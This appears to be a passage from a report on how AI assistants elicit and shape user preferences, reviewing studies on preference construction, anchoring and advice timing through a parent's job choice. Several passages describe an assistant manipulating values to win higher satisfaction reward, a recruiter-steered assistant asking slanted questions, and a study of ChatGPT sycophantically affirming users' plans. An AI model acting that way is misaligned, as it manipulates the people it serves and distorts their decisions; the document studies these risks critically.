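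If the parent can't say whether their time is worth more than $26 an hour, the assistant could ask them to describe a good week in each job, as the facilitators in Patient Priorities Care ask patients about a good day. If the parent says they would most miss putting their daughter to bed, the assistant can tell them that this points to the 36-hour job and ask whether it has understood them.

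## Whether people know their values before they see the options

An assistant that asks the parent whether an hour of free time is worth more than $26 assumes that the parent already has an answer. If so, the assistant can learn it by asking first. But if the parent forms an answer only while choosing, the assistant may record a passing guess, or its question may suggest a figure that the parent later mistakes for their own.

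In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic thinks two decades of experiments mostly support the view that people form their values when they have to judge or choose. He illustrates this view with an old joke about three baseball umpires, one of whom says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Of the other two, one calls pitches as he sees them, like a person who reports existing values with some error, and the other calls them as they are, like a person who knows their values outright.

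### Building a preference while answering

According to *Knowing What You Want* (2011), researchers who study choice have traditionally taken it on faith that people have fairly definite opinions about what they want, even if they have never put them into words, and that careful questions bring those opinions out without changing them. In standard economic theory, people can also rank all their options consistently and will choose the one they rank highest.

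Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people often have no existing ranking of the options, because they can process only so much information. They form a preference when they need one, using whatever strategy suits the task. Slovic lists some of these strategies: people go by the most important feature, ignore what the options have in common, or add a consideration that favours the option they are already leaning towards. He expects this when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include jobs and careers.

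The theory can allow that people have values. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012) that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they construct specific preferences from more basic values. The parent may have cared about family life for years and still have to work out what that implies about a 50-hour week.

### A preference that reverses

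If people simply reported existing preferences, two equivalent ways of asking would produce the same ranking. Economists call this procedure invariance. Slovic describes a test of it that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
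| $ bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

The two bets have the same average return:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Neither bet is better for everyone, so the choice depends on how a person feels about risk. Participants first chose between the bets, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% priced the $ bet higher. Even among people who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

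This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12, and is willing to buy or sell at those prices. She buys the $ bet for 12 chips, swaps it for the P bet, and sells that for 8. This leaves her with no bet and 4 fewer chips, and anyone who noticed could offer her the same trades again. The researchers made such trades with some participants.

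Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding by testing thirteen objections to it, including that people behave oddly when psychologists run an experiment. The reversals still occurred. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people get that kind of practice at choosing between job offers.

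The reversals probably happen because a question about price makes people focus on amounts of money. In a later experiment that Slovic describes, most reversals came from people overpricing the bet with the large prize. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

In a related experiment, people considered two road safety programmes. One saved more lives but cost more per life saved, and 67% of the people asked to choose picked it. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled it in so that the two programmes were equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think choosing between options encourages people to go by whatever matters most, which is easy to do and to justify, while filling in a number makes them weigh one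 thing against another.

An assistant could run into the same problem with the two jobs. "Which would you take?" may lead the parent to decide based on whatever seems most important, perhaps their daughter. "How much extra pay would make the longer hours worth it?" has to be answered in dollars, so it may give money more weight. Both questions sound like neutral ways of finding out the same thing. If the assistant asks both and gets conflicting answers, it has at least learned that the parent hasn't settled on a preference.

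### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people know how much ordinary products are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six items, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each item, students first said whether they would buy it at an effectively random price, the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so students had a reason to answer carefully.

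Students whose numbers were in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. For every item, students with above-average numbers offered at least 57% more than the rest. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard more than a trackball, which is a cheaper accessory, and the highly rated wine more than the lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an accident can set the first valuation and later valuations are consistent with it.

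They explain it by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Suppose someone would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and her number ends in 25. Her preferences don't determine whether she should accept $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. If someone then offers her a better bottle, she must value it at more than $25 to be consistent with her first answer.

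People might know better what something is worth once they have experienced it, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise that participants heard in advance. In one, 132 people listened to it for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. All of them then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. People in the 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents, while those in the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them hadn't closed after nine rounds.

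Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting figure either. When people bid against each other in small groups, the bids within a group became more alike, but groups that started from a high figure stayed well above groups that started from a low one. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested payment. Half considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and half considered the same amounts in reverse. By the last noise everyone had seen all three figures, yet those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who started at 10 asked for 45.

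The question about $26 an hour has the same form as the first step in these experiments, although the figure comes from the two offers and isn't arbitrary. But if the parent would accept anything from $15 to $40 for an hour of their time, they could answer either way, then treat their answer as a fact about themselves in the next decision. That is a reason to ask about evenings at home before mentioning any figure.

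The results may exaggerate how little people know about their values. Most participants were students at one university, the stakes were small, and few people have ever had to put a price on hearing an unpleasant noise. After one of the experiments, 90 students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The random figure had changed the payment they asked for but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise. They seemed to know how bad the noise was compared with other annoyances, but not how much money would make up for it.

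*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense even of whether an experience was good or bad, although they had already tried a sample of it.

### The defence of inherent preferences

Simonson agrees in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* that people often construct preferences, but thinks researchers have overemphasized this. In his view, much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. He also objects that some famous demonstrations used rather unusual tasks. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, says he accuses researchers of choosing methods that make an effect likely but the study less realistic.

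Simonson proposes that people also have inherent preferences, which are more stable and don't depend on context. Someone can be inclined to like a thing they have never seen, or one that doesn't exist yet. These preferences have the most influence when people experience the thing. On this view, when the parent responded warmly to a four-day week, the suggestion revealed a preference they already had.

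Experiments in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) support Simonson's point about comparisons. People said how much they would pay for CD players. One model held 20 discs, and the other held only 5 but had better sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%). People who saw just one player offered $256 for the 20-disc model and $212 for the 5-disc model. People who saw both offered $204 for the 20-disc model and $228 for the 5-disc model.

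Few people know whether 0.01% distortion is good or bad. When the researchers added that most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012%, the reversal disappeared, and people offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or both. They had probably cared about sound all along but couldn't tell what the number meant. An assistant could likewise describe a typical offer of share options before asking how the parent feels about theirs.

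Hsee and colleagues describe a similar reversal with salaries. One salary was higher but fell over four years, while the other was lower but rose. People who judged the salaries separately preferred the rising one, while people who compared them had a slight preference for the higher one. A user may therefore express different preferences to an assistant that discusses one job at a time than to one that compares jobs.

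*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction, since people can construct a preference and then keep it. Context can affect both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they do enjoy it. A 50-hour week may feel quite different in an office where everyone else leaves at five. The reply also describes the meaning of an "inherent" preference as unclear.

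It is hard to tell from a single conversation which side is right, because both expect the parent to express more preferences after seeing more options. They disagree about whether seeing different options would have given the parent different lasting preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say that most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when they are new to a subject. On this view, the parent might construct preferences about share options, if these are new to them, but would already have preferences about evenings with their daughter.

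### Broad values and particular trade-offs

The experiments mostly cast doubt on the stability of the prices and exact trade-offs people give. They cast much less doubt on the stability of broad values, which is where Patient Priorities Care starts. The parent could reliably know that family matters more to them than status and still give a different answer each time someone asks what an hour at home is worth.

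The evidence that broad values are stable is weaker than it may look, though. People can rank a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one without settled values. The ranking of annoyances is a better test, because a noise and a missed bus have little in common, but it is one result from 90 students.

A stable value may also do little to determine which option a person chooses. In the road safety experiment, people in both groups presumably thought lives mattered more than money, yet their answers implied opposite choices. A parent who puts family first could take the shorter hours to be at home more or the higher salary to pay for a bigger house. Asking about broad values first is therefore fairly safe, but the assistant still has to find out what the person thinks those values mean for this decision.

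### What people leave off their own lists

Even people with firm values may not think of them when asked. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) studied 28 business students choosing a summer internship. The students had a week to think about what they wanted from it, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. A few days after sending in their lists, they saw a master list of 29 objectives, such as developing leadership skills, meeting interesting people and being near family. They ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked which of these they had already listed.

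On average, students ticked 14.8 objectives, but they had listed only 6.8 of these themselves and had left out 7.9. They later rated each objective's importance from 1 to 9. The ones they had listed averaged 7.4 and the ones they had left out averaged 6.8, so students considered the omitted objectives nearly as important.

Ticking a box is easy, and people may agree that almost anything matters once they read it. To check for this, the researchers included an objective that no student had mentioned or ticked, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students were evidently not rating everything highly. But reading "meeting interesting people" may still have made some students want it, in which case the list created objectives as well as reminding students of them. The study also didn't test whether a fuller list changed anyone's choice of internship.

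Two other studies asked business students what had mattered, or should matter, in choosing a business school. In the one with 70 usable replies, students ranked their ten most important objectives about a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35% had left the objective they ranked first off their own lists, and 79% had left off at least one of their top five. These results complicate Keeney's own advice to start with values, since asking people for their objectives before showing them alternatives may bring out only about half of what they care about.

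An assistant that asks "What matters to you in a job?" should therefore expect an incomplete answer, even from someone who has thought about it. It could show a list instead, but then it has to choose the items. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested some alternatives. They think people leave objectives out both because they don't consider a wide enough range and because they don't think hard enough within the range they do consider.

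Naming categories helped people list more objectives without lowering the quality, as did warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. Showing them sample objectives, or challenging them without the warning, helped less. An assistant could start with the open question, then name a few categories, such as money, health, family and learning, and mention that most people miss something important on their first try. It could save a detailed list for the end, so the parent has a chance to find their own words first.

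### Questions that change the answer

The order matters because asking people about something can make it more important to them. A controlled experiment tested this with a shopping agent, a program that asks for a buyer's preferences about certain attributes and recommends products. All else being equal, an attribute carried more weight in people's purchases when the agent asked about it. The effect could also last into later choices made without the agent.

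If an assistant asks the parent about pay, hours and commuting but not about colleagues, the parent may give commuting more weight than they otherwise would, in this decision and the next one. Their answers would still look sincere. A recruitment company could exploit this by having its assistant ask only about the strengths of the jobs it wants to fill. Even an honest developer would have trouble choosing what to ask, because a short list leaves out things that matter to the user, while every item on a long list may gain importance just by being there.

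Avoiding questions wouldn't remove the problem. In *Agents to the Rescue?*, West, Ariely and colleagues (1999) describe an experiment in which a website's background wallpaper changed how much importance people gave to different attributes, and so what they chose. They also see some influence as useful. They recommend giving inexperienced buyers rating tasks, which require effort but teach them about the product and their own tastes. They think past choices can be a better guide for experienced buyers. Buyers who only receive recommendations, instead of working out their preferences with the program, may stay dependent on those recommendations.

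It can be hard to tell whether people are learning what they want or picking it up from the way someone presents the options. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, had students choose among everyday products such as toothpaste. One group saw two toothpastes, one better at freshening breath and the other at whitening teeth. Another group also saw a decoy, which was a slightly worse version of one of the two. Such a decoy tends to make the better version look more attractive.

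After about five minutes on an unrelated task, everyone saw the original pair again with a compromise option in between. People often choose the compromise when they are unsure what they want. Those who had seen decoys chose it 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen only the pair and 49% for a small group that had made no earlier choices. Shen and Liu conclude that the decoys helped people learn how much each attribute mattered to them. But the decoys were meant to tilt the comparison, so the students may have become more certain of a preference the researchers had partly given them.

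Nobody seems to know how long constructed preferences last. Shen and Liu cite one study in which they lasted for years and another, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), in which they faded within minutes.

Kramer's (2007) *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction* compared ways of measuring people's preferences before recommending a product, some of which made it easier for people to identify the preferences they had stated. People were more likely to choose the recommendation that best matched their measured preferences when they could easily identify those preferences. This effect appeared only among novices, and it disappeared when Kramer made the preferences harder to identify. He attributes the effect to how well people understand their own preferences.

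This is another reason for an assistant to say which of the user's answers led to its advice, as in "You said you want to be home for bedtime, and this job makes that possible." But Kramer measured whether people chose the matching product, not whether it was the best one for them. If the assistant's question shaped the answer, repeating it may make an inexperienced user more confident in a preference the assistant helped create.

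### Which values the assistant should serve

Suppose the parent starts a conversation leaning towards the 36-hour job. After twenty minutes of discussing savings, school costs and promotion, they lean towards the $90,000 one. The assistant may have helped them notice something they had overlooked, or it may have talked them out of what they cared about. A recommendation based on the values they started with would ignore what they have learned, but one based on the values they ended with would rely on values the assistant helped to form.

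The assistant could test whether values are stable by asking again on another day or in different words, and rely only on those that stay the same. This would filter out passing guesses. But the people who priced the noise were consistent for nine rounds after starting from an arbitrary figure, so a preference can be stable and still have no good basis. The test would also exclude values that had changed for good reasons. A doctor who held the woman with leukaemia to her earlier refusal of chemotherapy, despite the coming grandchild, would serve her badly.

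Another test is whether the person later endorses the values they acted on, once they know how things turned out. This allows people to change, but the choice itself can change them. A parent who takes the better-paid job may spend years among ambitious colleagues, come to value success, and be glad of the decision. The same parent might have been just as glad of the other job after years of evenings at home. If they would endorse either job after taking it, the assistant can't use their endorsement to decide which one to recommend. Satisfaction has a similar weakness. In the study of coffees and hotels by Halimeh and colleagues, people steered by the wording were as satisfied as everyone else.

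Endorsement is an especially risky training target for AI. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant according to how satisfied users are a year later. A parent who puts evenings first would rate the 36-hour job 7 out of 10. If the assistant first persuaded them that money mattered most, they would rate the better-paid job 9. The assistant would then get a higher reward for changing the parent's values than for serving them, even though nobody had designed it to manipulate people.

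Rewarding the assistant only for serving the parent's original values would remove that incentive. But the assistant would get no reward for helping the parent discover a value they had missed, and would lose reward if the parent changed their mind for good reasons. A developer who wants to allow some changes and not others has to decide what makes a change legitimate, and can't settle that by relying on the parent's first or last answer.

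In his review, Slovic suggests judging how people arrive at their values. He quotes colleagues who compare people who design questions about values to architects, because they help build a person's values rather than just uncover them. On this view, a good process is transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. Slovic also describes philosopher Douglas MacLean's work on informed consent in medicine. MacLean thinks doctors who explain options inevitably help construct their patients' preferences, so they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. He offers no simple rules for this, but expects it to take more conversation than usual.

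For the parent, the test could be whether they would keep their new preference if they knew what the assistant had asked, shown and left out. They might be happy to learn that a savings calculation had changed their mind, but not that the assistant had talked mostly about money because its developer had a deal with the employer.

An assistant can make this easier to judge by showing the parent their first answer next to their latest one: "You began by putting bedtime first, and since we went through the savings figures you've put pay first. Which should I go by?" The question may put some pressure on the parent to be consistent, but they can see what changed and when, and they can ask to go through the decision again without discussing money first.

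## Whether early advice distorts judgement and stating a view first protects it

An assistant can only show the parent how their answer has changed if it asked for one before giving any advice. Many people would favour that order anyway. They believe that a recommendation pulls people's judgement towards it, especially if they see it before they have thought about the question, and that people can protect themselves by stating their own view first.

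Even if early advice distorts judgement, stating a view first may not protect it, since someone may be just as easy to sway after writing down an opinion as before. The two claims also need different tests. Researchers can measure how much advice sways people by comparing those who see a recommendation with those who see a different one or none. To find out whether stating a view first helps, they have to compare people who state one before getting advice with people who get the same advice straight away.

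### Ratings that move towards a prediction

Streaming and shopping sites often predict how highly a user will rate an item. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether seeing the prediction changes the rating. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. One group saw no prediction. The others read that a recommender system expected them to give the show either 1.5 or 4.5. The researchers had made up both figures.

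People who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 before watching gave the episode an average of 3.48, while those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave it an average of 3.22, and only the low-prediction group differed significantly from them.

Some people saw the figure after watching the show but before rating it. Their average ratings were 3.43 and 2.88, and the timing made no significant difference. If a prediction worked by changing how people experience a show, for instance by making someone who expects a poor one notice the weak jokes, it should have had less effect on this group. The researchers think the figure influences people while they are working out their answer. Watching the show first therefore didn't protect people's judgement, though none of them had committed to a rating before they saw the figure.

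In the second experiment, a real recommender system picked an unseen show for each of 197 people and predicted how they would rate it. Some people saw the real prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and some saw no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the real prediction when people saw the raised one, and 0.12 points below it when they saw the lowered one. Seeing the real prediction made no detectable difference compared with seeing none.

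In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the predictions by up to 1.5 points in either direction. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of shift. Some people followed the predictions closely, while at least one tended to move the other way.

People may give a show a higher rating because they used the prediction to decide what a "4" means, not because they enjoyed the show more. Similarly, in the noise experiments, an arbitrary figure changed the payment people asked for but not how they ranked the noise against other annoyances. But recommendations can also change choices. In experiments on backpacks and hotels, people favoured the features of recommended items even when the recommendations were random.

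Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that displaying a site's predictions graphically weakened their influence on users' judgement, but no graphical display removed it.

### When following advice is reasonable

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that researchers are too quick to call the influence of advice a bias. Someone bidding on a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. Starting from a figure is a mistake only if the figure is irrelevant or the person adjusts too little.

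Collins criticises an experiment in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers said their AI was 85% accurate, but its real accuracy in the main task was about 60%. People who saw the AI's predictions did worse than people without AI when it was wrong, which the researchers called anchoring bias, but did better when it was right. These participants could have avoided the AI's mistakes only by ignoring it, which would have been unreasonable if they believed it was right 85% of the time. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people move too far away from good advice.

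The sitcom experiment partly supports him. Some participants read that the recommender system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. For them, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer significant. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, the journal version of the study, concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, so it isn't purely numerical. People apparently treated the prediction as evidence and gave it less weight when they had less reason to trust it.

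But it is hard to see what viewers could have learned from the prediction, since someone who has just watched a show knows better than any recommender system whether they liked it. Likewise, an assistant may know more than the parent about how often a 50-hour week turns into 60, but not about how much the parent would mind missing bedtime.

A bare recommendation mixes these two kinds of judgement. If the assistant only says "take the 36-hour job", the parent can't tell whether the advice rests on new information about the other employer or simply on giving more weight to free time. They need the reason to know how much the advice should count. Collins's objection is therefore stronger for the factual part of a recommendation than for the part that depends on values.

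### Patients who chose before the doctor advised

Models of shared decision making usually put the doctor's recommendation after the patient has formed a preference, so that it can't anchor that preference. Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, tested this order on a decision that depends on what the patient values. They recruited 208 patients in German psychiatric hospitals who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and were nearly ready to go home, and asked them to choose between two invented antipsychotic drugs. The drugs worked equally well and differed only in side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth.

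One group chose without advice. A second read the descriptions together with a note that their doctor recommended drug A. The third read the descriptions and chose a drug, then saw the same recommendation and chose again. The researchers expected most patients to prefer drug B, so they picked a recommendation that would usually go against what the patient wanted.

| Group | Chose drug A before any advice | Chose drug A in the end |
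|---|---|---|
| No advice (69 people) | 29 (42%) | 29 (42%) |
| Early advice (70 people) | Not asked | 36 (51%) |
| Late advice (69 people) | 22 (32%) | 49 (71%) |

Advice changed the minds of fewer than 71% of the late group, because 22 of the 49 people who ended up with drug A had already chosen it. The other 27 switched from drug B. They were 57% of the 47 people who had first chosen drug B, so stating a view first didn't protect most of them.

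The experiment provides weaker evidence that early advice affected people's choices. With about 70 people in each group, the nine-point gap between early advice and no advice could easily be due to chance. The late group also hadn't seen any advice when they made their first choices, so those choices can be combined with the no-advice group's. Together they give a baseline of 37% choosing drug A, and the share in the early-advice group was 14 points higher. Late advice raised the share choosing drug A by 39 points from the late group's first choices.

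Hamann and colleagues had expected the opposite result and could only speculate about the reasons. Patients may have given more weight to the most recent thing they read. A doctor who lets someone choose and then recommends the other drug may also seem more certain than one who gives an opinion at the start. Patients may not have wanted to contradict their doctor. The study's procedure might also have contributed, because being asked the same question again right after the advice can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

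The study has several weaknesses. The choice was hypothetical, and a researcher sat with each patient. The researchers assigned people to groups by taking questionnaires from a shuffled pile, which isn't strictly random. In a pretest with only 15 people, they had aimed for drugs that would split patients 20% to 80%, but 42% of the no-advice group chose the supposedly unpopular drug. "Less preferred" is therefore a rather weak description of that drug, though this doesn't explain why 27 people in the late group switched.

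An earlier experiment from the same research group suggests that patients' diagnosis affects how often they switch after receiving advice. In that experiment, 102 inpatients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis chose between two drugs, then received a fictitious doctor's recommendation for the other one. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched. In both groups, patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't. People who were unsure from the start may have been both more likely to switch and less satisfied, so the advice didn't necessarily cause the dissatisfaction. In the 2016 experiment, average satisfaction was much the same in all three groups, and patients who switched found the doctor's advice more helpful than those who kept their first choice did.

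Neither experiment tested an adviser who asks about a person's preference and then tries to serve it. In the 2016 experiment, the recommendation was the same whatever the patient had said, and it came without a reason. In the earlier one, the recommendation always went against the patient's first choice. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a first answer to protect people from advice that ignores or contradicts it, but not against asking the parent what matters and basing the recommendation on that.

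### Reading the reviews before the summary

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found an order effect in the direction Hamann and colleagues had expected. They had 278 Americans imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, rated the product again, read whichever they hadn't yet seen, and rated it a third time. The researchers rewrote some summaries to reverse their meaning, so a positive summary could accompany negative reviews.

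The AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews overall. They also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so they seem to have underestimated the summaries' influence.

Everyone in this experiment stated a view before seeing a summary, by rating the product from its description, but the summary could still change their minds. No group skipped the first rating, so we can't tell whether giving one reduced the summary's influence. Reading the reviews first did reduce it, which suggests that people resist advice better when they have seen some of the evidence themselves than when they have only stated an opinion.

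This might also explain the difference between the two studies. When the recommendation arrived, the patients in the late group had made a choice but had no more information about the drugs than those in the early group, whereas the shoppers who saw the summary last had already read what customers wrote. But the difference in authority between a patient's own doctor and a summary on a shopping site could matter just as much.

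The shopping experiment isn't a close match for the parent's decision. It used a summary of reviews, which is not a recommendation, and the researchers chose products whose quality people can judge in advance so that personal taste would matter less. They also had people shop for an imaginary friend so that their own needs and budget wouldn't affect their choices.

### Tasks with a correct answer

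Most experiments that compare advice before and after a first judgement use questions with a correct answer. In Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues' (2022) *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from an AI. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise.

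When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had its help from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Diagnosing first seems to have weakened the AI's influence without making radiologists more accurate. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who had AI help from the start, 90% for those who diagnosed first, and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings with the clearest answers, radiologists who diagnosed first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%).

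The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, so people tend to disregard advice that comes afterwards. If so, stating a view first makes people resist good advice as well as bad.

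The order mattered less when more was at stake. Radiologists in both groups agreed with the AI's flags about equally often for findings that needed urgent care (67% and 65%). The groups differed mainly on less serious findings, perhaps because radiologists looked harder for the dangerous ones whatever the AI flagged. A parent may likewise think harder about a job than about which film to watch, but 19 radiologists are too few to show that this would protect the parent's judgement.

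In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes abandoned a good judgement after seeing wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each case, and its rating contradicted the statements in one of them. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other half saw the rating first.

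In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first initially gave the right answer, compared with 37% of the other group when they later gave a judgement of their own. The gap narrowed once the AI's rating was on the screen and people could confirm or change it. Accuracy was then 43% among those who had judged first and 34% among those who hadn't, which wasn't a significant difference. The result was similar in a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, where 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who didn't were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

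Few people accepted the wrong rating; in the first experiment, 25 of 150 did. Subtracting these and the people who gave the right answer leaves 67 who chose "medium", including 32 of the 74 who had judged first. The wrong advice seems to have made people less certain more often than it convinced them. The parent might also become less certain if a recommendation goes against their first choice, and spend another week undecided.

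Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which judging first worked better. In one, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal, and those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw the advice first. In the other, people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. So judging first can help, but not reliably enough for a designer to assume it will.

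### How far people move from a first answer

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much weight someone gives to advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given it a weight of 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51 after making their own estimates. They moved towards the advice whether it would improve their first estimate or make it worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had already made a forecast similarly gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from an enterprise AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. These estimates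 count large disagreements more heavily. Averaging across participants instead gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

One possible reason that pathologists move halfway while radiologists hardly move at all is that pathologists give a number, which allows compromise. A pathologist can go from 40 to 50 without admitting to a mistake, but a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse a diagnosis. Whether a first answer protects someone's judgement may therefore depend partly on whether the question lets them revise that answer by small amounts.

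Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide the largest body of evidence for independent judgements. They reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate in every dataset, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

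In the more accurate arrangement, the first person never sees the advice, and a second person settles any disagreement, so the result doesn't show that one person gains by writing down an answer before seeing advice. The arrangement also takes more work, because 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person, depending on the dataset.

The arrangement did better because advised people rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, rejecting its answer 80% of the time compared with 47% for the second person. The second person's willingness to side with the AI helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. With a less accurate AI, advised people's reluctance to change their minds would have been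 more useful.

Two newer projects don't yet settle the matter because neither has reported results. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that directly compares showing AI advice first with asking for the person's judgement first. For *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, Rønning (2026) has finished collecting data from 102 people with leadership experience, about half the number he had planned for. His main test is whether people who have received helpful AI advice twice are more likely to follow misleading advice the third time. Everyone in that test answers before seeing the advice, so it will provide little evidence about order.

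### An adviser that adapts to the stated view

None of these experiments let the adviser hear the person's view and adjust to it in conversation, as an assistant can. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied such conversations in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, using a choice with no correct answer. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Before getting advice, participants in the first two groups stated how much they were thinking of giving.

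Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. The amount people first had in mind strongly predicted what they gave. Everyone who received advice had stated a view first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of the advice, or show that stating a view protected people's judgement. The averages could also be similar because advice led some people to give more and others to give less.

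People may have kept to their first view partly because the model gave them little reason to change it. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the user's perspective. In 87% of conversations, it explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the user planned to do, compared with 47% for human advisers.

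Asking for a user's view first can therefore change the assistant's advice as well as the user's resistance to it. Designers want this effect if a parent says they value being home for bedtime and the assistant looks for the job that best allows it, but it becomes sycophancy if the parent names a job and the assistant finds reasons to agree. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking what matters to the parent before asking which job they favour, or by basing its recommendation on the parent's values and ignoring their current favourite.

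### What carries over to questions of value

The results on accuracy don't transfer directly to questions about values. When a pathologist and an AI make separate estimates of the same quantity, their errors can partly cancel out, so it may be sensible for the pathologist to move towards the AI's estimate even if neither is especially reliable. The assistant has no separate measurement of what an hour of free time is worth to the parent, so the parent doesn't get closer to a correct answer by moving halfway towards a figure it suggests.

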